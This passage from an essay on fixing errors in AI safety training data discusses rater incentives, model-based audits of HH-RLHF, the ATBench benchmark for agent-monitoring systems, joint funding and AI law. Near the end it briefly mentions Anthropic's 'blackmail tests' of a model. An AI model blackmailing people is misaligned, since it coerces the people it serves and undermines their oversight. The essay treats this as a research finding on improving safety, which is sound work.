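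A contract could avoid some of these disputes by testing raters' accuracy only on clear-cut items and checking their consistency by repeating less clear ones. But strict tests can change what the data represents. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed on many prompts.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2022 explanation of how it collected preference data. Anthropic selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, didn't filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a return comparable to that of a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. This is a reasonable bet if mistakes are random, but less so if the instructions lead most workers to make the same mistake.

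A laboratory could pay raters a bonus for good audit results instead of rejecting batches. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues warn in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (2025) that relying only on financial rewards can backfire. They cite an experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Researchers promised some of them a reward, surprised others with one, and gave the rest nothing. The children who had expected a reward later spent less time drawing for fun, and their rewarded drawings were rated slightly worse.

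Santy and colleagues think something similar happens on labelling platforms. Buyers split the work into tiny, repetitive tasks, so workers stop caring about the result and look for shortcuts. Buyers respond with more controls and incentives, which make the work even less satisfying. The retail expert who used chatbots to meet Mercor's shrinking time limits fits this description.

This is a good argument against piece rates and constant surveillance, but a weaker one against bonuses for accuracy. Few people would compare violent responses for fun, so a bonus would take away less enjoyment. Santy and colleagues also cite several studies in which higher pay improved effort or quality. They suggest collecting data through games, but know of no machine-learning project that has kept this up for long. A game might suit red-teaming, since many people enjoy outwitting a chatbot, but it is harder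 to imagine a game that would get people to read a 20-page guideline about self-harm.

Steadier work could improve quality without any test. If teaching a worker a guideline takes ten hours at $30 an hour, and the worker then labels ten items an hour, training costs $1.50 per label over 20 hours of labeling but less than eight cents over 400 hours. Workers who stay longer would also have time to notice odd cases and ask about them. But the laboratory would have to promise work before knowing exactly what data it needs. Direct evidence on whether steadier contracts improve safety labels is lacking.

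### Models as auditors

Using models to check data can make checking cheaper, which gives laboratories less reason to skip it. Song and colleagues scored all 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in under ten hours on an A100 graphics chip. They then had Gemini compare the 8,500 most suspicious pairs with similar conversations, and it identified 3,873 flawed records. Having people recheck every pair would cost about $480,000, according to the earlier estimate.

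The researchers trained the same model on different versions of the data and measured how often it agreed with the labels in the original test set:

| Training data | Agreement with test labels |
|---|---:|
| Original | 68.45% |
| Flawed records deleted | 68.76% |
| All suspicious pairs deleted, without asking Gemini | 68.79% |
| Reversed labels corrected, other flawed pairs deleted | 68.96% |

The best version gained only half a percentage point, measured in a single full training run. The labels record general preferences, so this gain doesn't show that the model became safer. But because the cleaning is so cheap, even a small improvement can justify it. Most of the gain came without using Gemini, which suggests that a laboratory should try the simplest filter first.

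Models are less reliable when a label requires a detailed diagnosis. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 simulated records of AI agents using tools, for testing systems that monitor agents. Each record is labelled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones also have labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. Models wrote the records, and then a set of rules and another model filtered them.

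Five researchers from the team then reviewed the records, with at least two checking each one. They changed only five of the 1,000 verdicts, but they changed 165 detailed labels in 129 of the 497 unsafe records, or about a quarter.

| Label | Corrections |
|---|---:|
| Safe or unsafe | 5 |
| Source of the risk | 64 |
| How the agent failed | 67 |
| Harm | 34 |

A developer who saw only the verdicts might have concluded that people no longer needed to check the data. The value of human review therefore depends on how the developer will use the labels. If each reviewer spent 15 minutes per record at $30 an hour, the review would cost $15,000, or $3,000 per corrected verdict but about $90 per corrected detailed label.

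The software that produced the records had advance information on whether each one was supposed to be safe, so the low number of wrong verdicts doesn't mean that models can judge any agent this well. When GPT-5.4 judged the finished records without that information, it got 73.7% of the verdicts right but only 13.5% of the labels for how the agent failed.

Human review didn't settle every label either. The reviewers started from the existing labels, which may have made them less likely to disagree. Three other people independently labelled how the agent failed in 50 unsafe records, and they agreed with the final label only 67.3% of the time. Some of the categories are very similar, so clearer definitions might help more than another round of checking.

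Li and colleagues used this process to generate 2,000 more records and trained a small model on them. The model's accuracy at judging the safety of real agents' behaviour rose from 81.0% to 87.6% on another test. The human audit covered only the published benchmark, not these additional records, so the result is some evidence against requiring people to check every record.

The main danger of using models as auditors is that they may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the labels. Suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gets 1,000 wrong. If an auditor catches 90% of those mistakes, and its own mistakes are unrelated to the labeler's, 100 will remain. But if half the mistakes come from a misunderstanding both models share, the auditor will miss all 500 of those and 50 of the others, leaving 550. A manager who sees that it corrected 450 labels may still think the audit went well.

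Song and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own audit. Using judges from different companies helps, but it can't rule out a mistake they all make. A laboratory should therefore have people check some of the labels that all its models agree on, as well as the disputed ones. It could also write down the correct answers for a few hundred difficult cases before any model sees them.

### Jointly funded datasets

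Developers could share the cost of data that all of them need. In the earlier example, a $2 million correction would save each of ten developers $500,000. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $200,000 and still save $300,000 overall. A government or charity could also pay, so the work wouldn't be delayed while each developer waited for another to fund it.

Competitors can at least agree on a format for describing datasets, as they did with Croissant, which came from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Getting them to pay jointly for the data itself is harder. A developer may not want to reveal which attacks work on its models, and published attacks could help criminals. Developers also have different policies, so they might need different labels for the same conversation.

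Shared safety training data would work best where developers already agree, such as on refusing obvious help with serious crimes or on which emergency services operate in each country. Its funders should set aside money for corrections from the start. HH-RLHF had no such fund, and at least two groups cleaned it separately. Rival laboratories don't seem to have publicly tried paying jointly for the upkeep of such data, so the case for this remedy is mostly theoretical.

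### What the law requires

A legal duty can give companies a reason to check their data even when bad data mainly harms outsiders. Russom attributed much of companies' increased interest in data quality in 2005 to new financial laws. However, current AI laws mostly require developers to describe their data or safety plans, not to meet a standard for safety labels.

| Law | Date | Duty most relevant to data | Does it set a quality standard for safety data? |
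|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible | Only for data used in high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Publish a summary of training content and keep technical records | No |
| California's AB 2013 | January 2026 | Publish a summary of training datasets, including whether the developer cleaned them | No |
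| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a real quality standard. It covers labelling, cleaning and updating, and requires training data to be as complete and free of errors as possible for its purpose. But it applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, not to every chatbot. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may have to meet the standard without being able to see the preference data behind that model.

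The EU has also delayed this duty through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to let companies see the technical standards before they had to comply, and a rule about errors is hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure them.

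The amendment did make it easier to check data for certain biases. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect them. ComplexDiscovery reported that the amendment also left the duties for general-purpose models largely on schedule. Developers of these models must keep records that cover how they curated their data, and regulators can ask to see them. Regulators could learn a lot from these records, but the public gets only the summary.

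AB 2013 covers fine-tuning data as well as the text used in early training. Developers must disclose whether they cleaned or modified their datasets, but a truthful disclosure satisfies the law even if the cleaning was poor. SB 53 and the RAISE Act might improve safety data indirectly. California could penalise a developer under SB 53 for breaking a promise in its published framework to audit its labels regularly, but the law doesn't require developers to make that promise.

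Like conference checklists, stricter laws might produce more paperwork without better data, especially if regulators can't judge contested labels. A more practical rule might require a large developer to measure its error rates, keep the results, and show a regulator what it did about the worst ones.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

Evidence from ordinary companies and evidence from AI data support different remedies, so it makes sense to rank the two groups of remedies separately, strongest first.

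| Rank | Tried in ordinary companies | Best evidence |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Reserving time for maintenance | Du Pont's plants did better than similar plants |
| 2 | Measuring errors and removing causes | Redman's claims about four companies |
| 3 | Legal duties | Russom's explanation for companies' growing interest |
| 4 | Data stewards | Wide use, but no published trial |

| Rank | Tried on AI data | Best evidence |
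|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Using models to edit or clean data | Researchers retrained models and measured the results |
| 2 | Human review of detailed labels | The ATBench team counted its corrections |
| 3 | Publication and documentation rules | NeurIPS papers reported more than journal papers |
| 4 | Hidden tests and bonuses for raters | Theory and tests of raters' behaviour |

Steadier work and joint funding don't appear in either table because there is almost no direct evidence about them.

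Model-based curation ranks first on AI data mainly because of Anthropic's work after the blackmail tests. Having Claude rewrite its answers to fit the company's constitution greatly changed its behaviour, with a far larger effect than Song and colleagues got from correcting old labels. Both methods are cheap enough for most developers to try. The risk of shared mistakes doesn't justify avoiding them, but it is a reason to add some human review.

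Reserving time for maintenance has a good record in chemical plants, but it may not work as well for safety data, because people can disagree for years about whether a label is wrong, which is harder to establish than whether a pump is broken. A laboratory could test this itself. With 20 safety datasets, for example, it could pick ten at random, give each a steward and a small maintenance budget, and compare the two groups' error rates and costs a year later.
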